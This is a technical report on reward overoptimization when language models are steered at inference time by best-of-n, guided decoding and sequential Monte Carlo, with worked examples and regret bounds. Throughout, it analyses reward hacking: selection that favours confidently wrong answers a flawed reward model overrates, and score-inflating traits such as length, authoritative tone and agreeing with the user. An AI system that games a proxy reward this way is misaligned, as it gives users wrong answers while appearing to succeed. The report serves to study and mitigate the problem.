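# Reward overoptimization when steering language models at inference time: what sequential Monte Carlo theory predicts

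## Steering a language model with an imperfect reward model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when they were drawn, so for a given prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution over answers y. The base model is the model we want better answers from, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that it produces answer y.

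Developers can get better answers from a language model by training it further, or by leaving it unchanged and using more computation per prompt. In the second approach, called steering at inference time (while the finished model is running), the system generates several candidates, scores them with a second model, and favours those with high scores. The simplest form, best-of-n, draws n complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. Reward-guided decoding uses the scores while the answer is still incomplete, and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) does this for a whole population of partial answers at once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same sort of score to retrain the model. All of these methods depend on a scoring model that makes mistakes.

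### Proxy reward and true reward

The usual name for the scoring model is a reward model, and developers usually train it on comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then adjusts a scoring function r̂ until its scores account for the recorded choices as well as possible. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the annotator prefers y to y′ is

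1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′))))

Two responses with equal scores are each preferred half the time, and a response that scores two points higher than another is preferred about 88 per cent of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

The score r̂ is the proxy reward, and the quality it should measure is the true reward, r*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give as examples of r* whether people prefer the answer, whether a proof passes a checker and whether code passes its tests. A system choosing between candidates does not have r*, but experimenters need some version of it to measure the effect of steering. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place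 of human annotators, trained proxies on its judgements, and tracked both scores as they optimised harder against the proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, built a larger version with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In one variant, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6 per cent of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Experiments of this kind measure how far a small model departs from a large one, so they can't detect what the large model gets wrong about people.

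The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between the two rewards to lossy compression. The reward model reduces many features of an answer to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. In one of the survey's examples, a valid proof and a fabricated argument score identically. Length, tidy formatting, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user all tend to raise the score because they correlated with approval in the training data, and they are easier to produce than a correct argument.

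A reward model with a low average error can still be very wrong about rare answers. Huang and colleagues measure the error as the mean squared difference between the reward model's score r̂ and the true reward r* over answers from the base model. An answer that the base model gives once in a thousand times contributes only a thousandth of its squared error to that mean. If the reward model overrates such an answer, selecting by score makes it more likely to be chosen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid is typically more than the item is worth.

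### A wrong answer with a high score

Suppose a school problem asks what twelve notebooks cost when they come in packs of three at $4 a pack. The right answer is $16. Half of the base model's answers are short and wrong, 49 per cent are short and right, and the remaining 1 per cent are long and wrong. The long answers restate the question, set out numbered steps, multiply twelve by four, double-check the multiplication, and conclude that the notebooks cost $48. The reward model gives the short wrong answers 0.2, the right ones 0.7 and the long ones 1.0. The true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

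Best-of-n returns the $48 answer whenever it is among the candidates, so it returns a right answer with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. This probability rises from 49 per cent at n = 1 to a peak of 93 per cent at n = 6, then falls to 37 per cent at n = 100 and below 1 per cent at n = 500. The expected proxy reward keeps rising as n increases.

This is overoptimization, also called reward hacking. Selecting harder on the proxy reward raises it but lowers the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues define this formally for a method with one strength parameter, such as n. Overoptimization occurs if the parameter has a threshold past which the expected true reward is lower, even though the proxy reward and the distance from the base model keep growing.

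The effect also occurs with real models. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-n with 8,192 candidates on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school maths problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini as the base. Accuracy was 5.61 per cent lower than the base model's with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, but 13.12 per cent higher with a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Measuring the distance from the base model

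Any steering method moves probability away from the base model, and the theory needs ways to say how far. For two distributions P and Q over answers:

- KL divergence: KL(P ‖ Q) = E_P[log(P/Q)], the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over answers from P.
- Chi-square divergence: χ²(P ‖ Q) = E_Q[(P/Q − 1)²] = E_P[P/Q] − 1, which reacts much more strongly to answers that are rare under Q and common under P.
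- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of answers. It runs from 0 to 1.

Definitions of chi-square differ by a factor of one half. Huang and colleagues include a ½, while Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, do not. The rest of this report uses the version above, without the ½, so chi-square values from Huang and colleagues need doubling. In this convention, KL is at most log(1 + χ²), a standard inequality listed in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). Total variation has the same problem to a lesser extent. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) omits the ½ from its definition, but most work on steering includes it.

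### The tilted target

How hard should a system push towards high scores? A common answer is to maximise the expected proxy reward minus a charge for leaving the base model:

F(π) = E_π[r̂(x, y)] − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The price of divergence is 1/λ, which many papers write as β. (Aouad and colleagues use the letter β for λ itself, which is a trap when comparing settings.) The distribution that maximises F is the tilted target:

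π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(λ r̂(x, y)) / Z

where Z, the average of exp(λ r̂) under the base model, makes the probabilities sum to one. The number λ is the inverse temperature. At λ = 0 the target is the base model, and as λ grows the probability piles up on the top scorers.

The proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms in the definition gives λ r̂ = log(π_λ/π_ref) + log Z. Substitute this for r̂ in F, for an arbitrary distribution π. The log-ratio π_λ/π_ref from the reward and the log-ratio π/π_ref from the penalty then combine, π_ref cancels, and what remains is

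F(π) = (1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π_λ is the unique maximiser. Sampling from π instead of π_λ lowers the objective by exactly KL(π ‖ π_λ)/λ. A general identity, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, underlies this result. *Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation* (2020) states it for arbitrary distributions.

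RLHF trains a model towards this target, while SMC methods try to sample from it directly. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) sets up the problem this way for language models. SMC methods have to approximate because, as Khalaf and colleagues point out, drawing even one token exactly from the tilted target requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text so far, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length.

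The KL charge is there to prevent overoptimization; *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026), on image-generating diffusion models, gives exactly that as its purpose. The notebook problem makes it possible to work out how much protection the charge gives:

| λ | Share of $48 answers | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
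| 0 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 3.84 |

The penalty helps if λ is small enough, but how small depends on errors in the reward model that nobody has measured. The true reward peaks near λ = 5.5. At λ = 20, nine in ten answers are wrong, even though the penalty still applies and the target is still the exact optimum of F.

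The derivative of the expected proxy reward with respect to λ is the variance of r̂ under π_λ, so the expected proxy reward never falls as λ increases. The derivative of the expected true reward is the covariance of r̂ and r* under π_λ. Overoptimization begins where this covariance turns negative, which means that among the answers the tilted target now favours, higher-scoring ones tend to be worse. This can happen even when score and quality are positively correlated on the base model's own answers, as they are in the notebook problem.

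The true reward can also recover after it declines. If we add a fourth kind of answer that is right, scores 1.5 and appears once in a billion draws, the true reward rises, falls, and then rises again at very large λ. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this example shows that the theorem is too general. For the tilted target, there is at most one turning point when quality first rises and then falls with the score, as in the original three-answer problem.

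### Target error and sampling error

A steered system can disappoint for two separate reasons. The tilted target may be a bad thing to aim at, or the system may fail to hit it. Write J(π) for the expected true reward under π, and let μ be the distribution of the answers that the system really returns. Let π* be whatever distribution one would like to match, for instance one that always gives a best answer. If true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then

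J(π*) − J(μ) ≤ [J(π*) − J(π_λ)] + R_max · TV(μ, π_λ)

The left side is the shortfall in true reward. The bracket is the target error, which is the shortfall of the tilted target itself. It depends on the reward model and on λ, and more sampling does not change it. The last term bounds the sampling error.

The inequality follows from adding and subtracting J(π_λ) on the left. The term left to bound is J(π_λ) − J(μ), which is the sum over answers of r*(y) · (π_λ(y) − μ(y)). Only answers that μ produces less often than π_λ does can increase this sum. Each contributes at most R_max times the difference in probability, and these differences add up to the total variation between π_λ and μ. Huang and colleagues take the same step in their analysis of best-of-n, with a different distribution in place of π_λ.

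SMC theory is about the last term. Golowich and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the distribution of SMC's output and its target, and under their conditions the bound shrinks as the number of particles (partial answers in the population) grows. They write r* for the reward that defines the target, and they assume that the algorithm evaluates it exactly on finished answers. In the terms used above, r* is exp(λ r̂), although the notation may suggest true quality. The theorem does not involve true quality, so even a perfect sampler can be sampling from a badly chosen target.

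In the notebook problem at λ = 20, perfect sampling from the target gives a right answer 11 per cent of the time. Sampling from the base model gives a right answer 49 per cent of the time, even though its total variation distance from the target is 0.88. Going from the base model to perfect sampling therefore lowers accuracy by 38 percentage points. At λ = 5, perfect sampling is right 85 per cent of the time, so better sampling raises accuracy.

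The bound is also pessimistic because it treats every difference between μ and π_λ as though it changed the true reward by the full R_max. Two samplers that produce the same correct solutions in different words can be far apart in total variation but equal in true reward. Golowich and colleagues make this point about maths problems, where the wording of a solution may hardly matter. In their experiments, the quantities in the theory predicted the sampling error of SMC, but not necessarily its final accuracy.

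Sampling error is hard to measure on a real system because computing total variation over all possible answers is intractable. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead compares the distribution of rewards in the sampler's output with the distribution implied by the target. This is a sensible check on the sampler, but it uses proxy rewards, so at λ = 20 a perfect sampler would pass it while getting 89 per cent of its notebook answers wrong.

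## How best-of-n, guided decoding and particle filtering work, step by step

Steering methods differ in when they score the text and how they use the scores. The simplest methods score only complete answers.

### Choosing among complete answers

Best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw n complete answers independently from the base model.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

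Soft best-of-n, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, replaces the last step with a weighted lottery:

1. Draw n complete answers independently from the base model.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Compute exp(λ × score) for each answer and divide by the total, so that the results sum to one.
4. Pick one answer at random with these probabilities and return it.

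At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and the result is an ordinary draw from the base model. At λ = 5 a candidate that scores 1.0 is 4.5 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.7, and at λ = 20 it is about 400 times as likely. As λ grows further, the top scorer takes all the probability and the method becomes best-of-n. (The 2025 paper uses λ for the temperature, which is the inverse of λ here. Khalaf and colleagues use the same λ as this report.)

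The exponential comes from importance sampling, a general technique for learning about one distribution from draws made from another. Each draw gets an importance weight, equal to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal is the base model and the target is the tilted target, the weight of an answer is

π_λ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = exp(λ r̂(x, y)) / Z

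Nobody can compute Z for a real model, but Z is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we divide each weight by the sum of the weights. Importance sampling with this division is called self-normalised. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) explains that soft best-of-n is self-normalised importance sampling followed by one random pick.

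With finitely many candidates, the output only approximates the tilted target. If π_n,λ is the distribution of the returned answer, then *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

KL(π_λ ‖ π_n,λ) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π_λ ‖ π_ref) / n)

In the notebook problem, the chi-square divergence is 1.1 at λ = 5 and 79 at λ = 20. Bringing the bound down to 0.10 takes ten candidates at λ = 5 and about 700 at λ = 20. For scores between 0 and 1, the chi-square divergence can be as large as sinh²(λ/2), or roughly e^λ/4, so in the worst case the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with λ. The paper argues that the 1/n rate is the best possible, but that seems wrong. Expanding its exact formula for π_n,λ, with λ fixed and scores bounded, shows that the total variation error shrinks like 1/n and the KL divergence like 1/n².

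### Guiding an answer while the model writes it

Best-of-n pays for every token of an answer that went wrong in its first line. Guided decoding scores the text as it grows. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, do this for every token:

1. Take the k tokens that the base model rates as most likely to come next.
2. Append each of them to the text so far and score the result with the reward model.
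3. Multiply that score by a weight w and add it to the base model's own output for the token.
4. Append the token with the highest total, or draw one at random with probabilities that increase exponentially with the total.
5. Repeat until the answer is long enough.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56 per cent higher than without guidance. This is a gain in proxy reward, because the same reward model guided and graded the answers. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the guided answer better or tied in 64.33 per cent of comparisons. When Khanov and colleagues raised w too far, the average proxy reward fell. Under overoptimization as defined earlier, the proxy keeps rising, so this is a different problem. They suspect that a large w favours tokens with a high immediate reward at the expense of the whole answer.

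Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, uses a scorer trained for partial answers. It predicts the average reward that the answer will get if the base model finishes it. In the token-level version, the system draws the next token with probability proportional to the base model's probability times exp(λ × predicted reward). The block-level version works like a series of small best-of-n contests:

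1. Draw K continuations of M tokens each from the base model.
2. Score each continuation with the partial-answer scorer.
3. Append the one with the highest score and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the answer ends.

If a block is as long as the whole answer, this method is the same as best-of-K. With shorter blocks, Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-K using a K up to ten times smaller. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses blocks to steer by several rewards at once. Its 16-token blocks with K = 4 beat best-of-16 on the worst-case reward.

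Block-level decoding can select strongly even with a small K, because it selects again at every block. The KL divergence of best-of-K from the base model is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, and Mudgal and colleagues multiply this bound by the number of blocks for block-level decoding. For a 256-token answer, the bound is 10.2 for block-level decoding with K = 4 and 16-token blocks, and 1.8 for best-of-16. These are upper bounds, so the actual gap may be smaller. Still, a comparison of the two methods at equal K or equal compute probably involves different amounts of selection.

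Where a block ends also matters, since a reward model may score a good partial answer lower just because it stops in the middle of a word. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) steers models that describe images, and scores candidates only at the ends of sentences. With 30 candidates per sentence and a reward for avoiding invented objects, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 15.05 to 4.53 per cent. With a reward only for the number of real objects mentioned, that share rose to 24.20 per cent.

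### Following a single answer to the tilted target

Controlled Decoding does not sample from the tilted target, even with a perfect scorer. Suppose every completion after token A scores 0.5, while half of the completions after token B score 0 and half score 1. The expected reward is 0.5 after both tokens, so the token-level rule treats them alike. The tilted target depends on the average of exp(λ r̂) over the completions. At λ = 5 this average is 12 after A and 75 after B, so the target multiplies the odds of B over A by about six. Mudgal and colleagues say that they solve a different problem, in which the KL penalty applies token by token.

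To reach the tilted target, the final score of an answer has to be exp(λ r̂), and the value function V* of a partial answer is the average of exp(λ r̂) over the base model's completions. The system then draws each next piece of text with probability proportional to its base probability times V*(new), where "new" is the partial answer with that piece added. Since V*(old) is the average of V*(new) over the base model's next pieces, the exact probability is

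π_ref(next piece | old) × V*(new) / V*(old)

When we multiply these probabilities over a whole answer, each V* in a numerator cancels with the same V* in the next denominator, leaving only the last numerator, exp(λ r̂), and the first denominator, Z. The product is therefore π_ref(y | x) exp(λ r̂(x, y))/Z, which is exactly the tilted target, so the system can sample from the target by writing only one answer.

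In practice the system has a process reward model V̂ instead of V*. The scores V̂(new) no longer average to V̂(old), so the factors don't cancel, and some answers come out too often. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* treats this rule as SMC with one particle. If every V̂(old) is within a factor 1 + ε of the average V̂(new), the total variation error after t steps is at most 2tε. With an ε of half a per cent, this bound reaches 1 after 100 steps and guarantees nothing. A single pass cannot correct the error, but the same paper shows that further passes can make it as small as desired. The system writes one complete answer after another, and a Metropolis–Hastings test, a random accept-or-reject rule, decides whether each new answer replaces the current one.

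### Sequential Monte Carlo

SMC spends its extra computation differently, by following N partial answers at once. Golowich and colleagues analyse this version:

1. Start with N empty answers to the prompt.
2. **Extend.** For each particle, draw the next piece of text from the base model.
3. **Weight.** Give each particle the weight V̂(new)/V̂(old).
4. **Normalise.** Divide each weight by the sum of the weights.
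5. **Resample.** Draw N particles with replacement, using the normalised weights as probabilities. Some particles get several copies and others disappear.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the answers are complete. At the last step, V̂(new) is exp(λ r̂) for the finished answer.
7. Return one of the N particles at random.

A piece may be a token, a sentence or a reasoning step. If the proposal differs from the base model, the weight also needs the factor π_ref/q, where q is the probability that the proposal gave to the new piece. Even lowering the sampling temperature makes this factor necessary, unless we count the model at that temperature as the base model.

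For example, four particles might start as copies of the same partial answer, which has a score of 0.4. In one step, each draws a different next sentence, and the new scores are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Particle | V̂(old) | V̂(new) | Weight | Normalised weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
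| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The effective sample size is (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)² / (2² + 1² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 16/5.5, or about 2.9. In other words, the four weighted particles are worth about as much as 2.9 equally weighted ones. (A value near 1 is a warning sign of weight collapse.)

With independent draws in step 5, A gets two copies on average but disappears in 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, of cases. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) lists stratified, residual and systematic resampling as lower-variance alternatives. Residual resampling first assigns the whole-number part of each expected copy count, so A is certain to get two copies and B one, and only the last place is drawn at random, between C and D.

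The new score is divided by the old one because the parent's score already affected how many copies it received at the previous step, and weighting by V̂(new) alone would count it twice. A particle whose score stays at 0.8 gets a weight of 1, and so does one whose score stays at 0.4.

The division also connects SMC to soft best-of-n. If we skip resampling and multiply each particle's weights together over all the steps, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving exp(λ r̂) divided by a constant that all particles share. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the same cancellation and calls the result sequential importance sampling. If we then pick one finished answer with probability proportional to its weight, we have soft best-of-n. So SMC is soft best-of-n with resampling along the way, and the intermediate scores affect how many particles it needs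 but not which target it approaches.

### Particle filtering on maths problems

The best-known application to reasoning, *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025), departs from this recipe. It resamples at each step with probabilities proportional to exp(current score), without dividing by anything from the previous step. For the four particles above, the probabilities would be 0.36, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.20. These are more even than 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, but the advantage of a high score accumulates. At every step, a particle that stays at 0.8 gains a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, over one that stays at 0.4, which compounds to a factor of about 55 after ten steps. The method therefore approaches a distribution tilted by the sum of the scores at all steps, so theorems about the tilted target don't directly apply to it.

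It works well all the same. With a budget of 64 answers per problem and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, Puri and colleagues measured these accuracies, in per cent, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Base model | One answer | Best-of-n | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
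| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

DVTS is a parallel form of beam search, which always extends the partial answers with the highest scores. Particle filtering beat DVTS by 7 to 9 points with the general-purpose Llama models and by about 2 with the specialised Qwen models. On AIME 2024, a harder contest with only 30 problems, it led by one or two problems. Puri and colleagues estimate that particle filtering needs 4 to 16 times less computation. To match particle filtering with 8 particles, DVTS needed a budget of 32 with the 1B Llama model and 128 with the 8B one.

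Their explanation is that search aims for the single highest score, where errors in the reward model do the most damage, while sampling keeps a wider range of candidates. The lead over DVTS fits this explanation, since both methods score partial answers. The lead over best-of-n is weaker evidence, because pruning bad answers early would help even with a perfect reward model. Testing the explanation directly would require tracking proxy and true reward as the budget grows, not just measuring accuracy at a given budget.

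The same paper also reports smaller experiments on the filter's settings. A process reward model gives one score per step, but the filter needs one score per particle. On 100 of the problems, scoring the whole partial answer at once worked better than using the last step score, the lowest step score or the product of all of them. Repeating the filter several times with fewer particles was not markedly better than one large run with the same compute. Several independent groups of 16 particles did somewhat better than a single large population.

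### What n and N control

In best-of-n, the number of candidates, n, sets the strength of selection. In SMC, λ sets that strength by fixing the target distribution, and the number of particles, N, sets how closely the output approaches the target. The number of candidates in soft best-of-n works like N in SMC, not like n in best-of-n.

In the notebook problem, best-of-n with 500 candidates is almost always wrong. Soft best-of-n with λ = 5 and the same 500 candidates is right 85 per cent of the time, which matches the accuracy of the tilted target, and more candidates won't change that. Phan and colleagues prove more generally that, at a fixed λ, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model never exceeds that of the tilted target, however many candidates are drawn. They estimate this divergence by averaging log n minus the entropy of the normalised weights over many sets of candidates.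 The average is an upper bound on the divergence of soft best-of-n and exceeds the tilted target's divergence by at most log 2.

More samples can still reduce accuracy if λ is too high. At λ = 20, soft best-of-n is right 93 per cent of the time with 6 candidates but 13 per cent with 500, because more candidates bring it closer to a target distribution that is right only 11 per cent of the time. It does well with 6 candidates only because it approximates that target poorly.

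Golowich and colleagues tested how N affects SMC on real models, using a task where they could sample the target directly. The base and target were the same language model with different prompts. SMC's sampling error fell as N rose from 2 to 128 and was consistently lower than that of best-of-n or sequential importance sampling.

In many deployments, however, SMC ends by returning the particle with the highest final score instead of a random one. Golowich and colleagues describe this as typical on maths problems. They did it with N = 32 on MATH500, and SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 for the vast majority of problems. Puri and colleagues' algorithm returns all the particles, so the user has to choose one, and the top scorer is the obvious choice.

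Returning the top-scoring particle applies best-of-n selection to candidates that already lean towards high scores. Suppose SMC samples the notebook target at λ = 5 perfectly, so that 7.8 per cent of the particles are $48 answers. A random particle is right 85 per cent of the time, but the top scorer of 32 independent particles is right only 7 per cent of the time, because a $48 answer is almost certain to be among them. Ordinary best-of-32 would be right 72 per cent of the time. Real particles share ancestors and so are less varied, which should soften the effect. Even so, increasing N under this final rule strengthens selection, as in best-of-n, and a guarantee that SMC approaches its target doesn't apply to the answer that the user sees.

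### What each method costs

Let L be the length of an answer in tokens. The example in the table uses L = 512, 16 candidates or particles, blocks or steps of 32 tokens (so H = 16), and k = 10 for ARGS.

| Method | Generated tokens | Scoring calls | Example: tokens, calls | Scoring rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, soft best-of-n | n × L | n | 8,192, 16 | 1 |
| ARGS | L | k × L | 512, 5,120 | L |
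| Controlled Decoding, token level | L | L | 512, 512 | L |
| Controlled Decoding, block level | K × L | K × L/M | 8,192, 256 | L/M |
| SMC | N × L | N × H | 8,192, 256 | H |

Block-level decoding and SMC generate as many tokens as best-of-n with the same number of candidates. For SMC this requires prefix caching, which stores the computation on the text so far so that copies of a particle can share it. Both methods need more computation than best-of-n for scoring. If the reward model rereads each partial answer from the start, 16 equally spaced calls make it process 8.5 times as much text as a single call at the end. The added computation is substantial when the scorer is larger than the base model, as it was in most of Puri and colleagues' experiments.

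With enough hardware, all the candidates can run in parallel, so the waiting time depends mainly on L and the number of scoring rounds. At each SMC step, resampling can't start until the slowest candidate has finished. Only guided decoding can show the user text before the answer is complete. ARGS can show each token as it is chosen, and block-level decoding can start showing text after the first M tokens. Best-of-n and SMC can't do this because the candidate that is ahead halfway through may not be the one selected at the end.

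## Choosing the number of samples in best-of-n

Best-of-n has only one setting, the number of samples n. Raising n makes the candidates more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Finding the best n for the notebook problem required knowing every probability and every true reward exactly, and nobody knows these for a real model. The theory instead uses two summary quantities, the reward model's average error and the base model's coverage of good answers.

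### How far selection can move the base model

Best-of-n can return an answer y only if at least one of the n independent draws is y. Each draw is y with probability π_ref(y | x), so this happens with probability at most n · π_ref(y | x). Best-of-n therefore makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, whatever rule picks the winner. For example, if the base model gives an answer with probability 0.001, best-of-10 returns it with probability at most 0.01.

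The KL bound from the discussion of block-level decoding gives a different picture of the same shift. To derive it, suppose the scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, and describe each answer by its quantile u, the share of the base model's answers that score lower. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. The average of log u is −1/n, so

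KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

A language model's answers are discrete, so the formula gives only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gap between this bound and the true value can grow without limit, at least as fast as log(n·p), where p is the base model's probability of the top-scoring answer. In the notebook problem, where 1 per cent of answers share the top score, the formula gives 5.2 at n = 500, compared with a true value of 4.5, and 8.2 at n = 10,000, compared with a true value of 4.6.

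Because KL grows only logarithmically with n, it understates how much more likely a large n can make an individual answer. Between n = 16 and n = 256, KL rises from 1.8 to 4.5, while the cap on how much more likely an answer can become rises sixteenfold. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) notes that KL also limits the benefit, since the expected true reward can exceed the base model's by at most R_max · √(KL/2). The paper states this for selection on the true reward, but the same step works for any selection rule. With rewards between 0 and 1, this limit exceeds 1 from n = 20 onward, so it no longer restricts the possible improvement.

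### A bound on the loss

Let ε_RM be the reward model's root-mean-square error over answers from the base model, π_ref, and let π* be the distribution one would like to match. C measures coverage. It is the average of π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over answers from π*, which equals 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref), and a small C means good coverage. If a tenth of the base model's answers are right, and π* is the base model restricted to those, the ratio is 10 for every right answer, so C = 10.

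For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that once n is at least of order C log(1/ε_RM),

J(π*) − J(best-of-n) ≲ C log(1/ε_RM)/n + √n · ε_RM

where ≲ hides constant factors. The left side is the loss in expected true reward compared with π*, which the literature calls regret.

The error term is √n · ε_RM because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. The mean squared error over its output is therefore at most n · ε_RM², and the mean absolute error is at most √n · ε_RM.

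The coverage term, C log(1/ε_RM)/n, is the loss from having only n draws to find an answer as good as one from π*. Huang and colleagues build on rejection sampling, roughly as follows. Suppose a rejection sampler with access to π* goes through the n draws in order and accepts each with probability proportional to π*/π_ref. An acceptance probability can't exceed 1, so the sampler must cap the ratio at some M. Since C is the average ratio under π*, answers with ratios above M make up at most C/M of π*. The sampler accepts a draw with probability about 1/M, so it rejects all n with probability about e^(−n/M). Choosing M = n/log(1/ε_RM) makes this failure probability about ε_RM, and the loss from the cap is then at most C log(1/ε_RM)/n. Best-of-n doesn't use π*, but from the same draws it always returns an answer with a proxy reward at least as high as that of the sampler's choice. Converting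 proxy reward back into true reward adds the error term once for each method.

The coverage term falls with n and the error term rises. They are equal at

n ≈ (C log(1/ε_RM)/ε_RM)^(2/3)

and the loss there is of order (C · ε_RM² · log(1/ε_RM))^(1/3).

A cleverer proof could not improve the bound by much. The worst reward model for a given n is wrong about answers that turn up about once in n draws. Suppose ε_RM = 0.01 and all of this error comes from a group of answers that make up 1/400 of the base model's output. These answers are worse than all the others by 0.2, but the reward model ranks them just above the others. Best-of-400 returns one of them 63 per cent of the time and loses 0.13, compared with an error term of 0.2 in the bound. Best-of-10 returns one only 2.5 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that such problems exist for every n, with a loss of order √n · ε_RM up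 to logarithmic factors, even when coverage is good.

They also prove that for every n there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n loses about ε_RM^(2/3). Every method must lose at least ¼ · √C · ε_RM in the worst case when C is at least 16, because a reward model with error ε_RM can fail to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Reducing the reward model's error tenfold could therefore cut the worst-case loss tenfold, but best-of-n guarantees only a reduction by a factor of about 4.6. Selection rules that discount high scores can close this gap.

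### When coverage is uniform

Best-of-n does better when the ratio π*/π_ref is bounded over all answers, rather than just small on average. Let C_∞ be its largest value. Setting the picker's ceiling at C_∞ then causes no loss, which leaves only the chance of rejecting every draw, about e^(−n/C_∞). This chance falls exponentially in n rather than as 1/n, so n ≈ C_∞ log(1/ε_RM) is enough. Stopping at this n keeps the error term small, and the loss is of order √(C_∞ · log(1/ε_RM)) · ε_RM, close to the limit for any method.

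The table drops all constants and sets C, or C_∞, to 10.

| ε_RM | Best n, average coverage | Bound on loss | Best n, uniform coverage | Bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,700 | 0.08 | 69 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 280 | 0.33 | 46 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 70 | 0.84 | 30 | 0.32 |

With average coverage and ε_RM = 0.05, the bound allows a loss of 0.84 on a scale that only runs to 1, so it guarantees almost nothing. The figures show that a worse reward model calls for a smaller n, but they can't be used to set n directly, because the true constants could change the best n several-fold and both C and ε_RM vary from prompt to prompt.

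Huang and colleagues expect C_∞ to be much larger than C in general. But when every answer is either right or wrong, the base model restricted to right answers is an ideal π*, and the ratio of π* to the base model is the same for every right answer. Then C_∞ = C = 1/p, where p is the base model's accuracy on that prompt, and the better bound applies. Much of the use of best-of-n in maths and code is of this kind.

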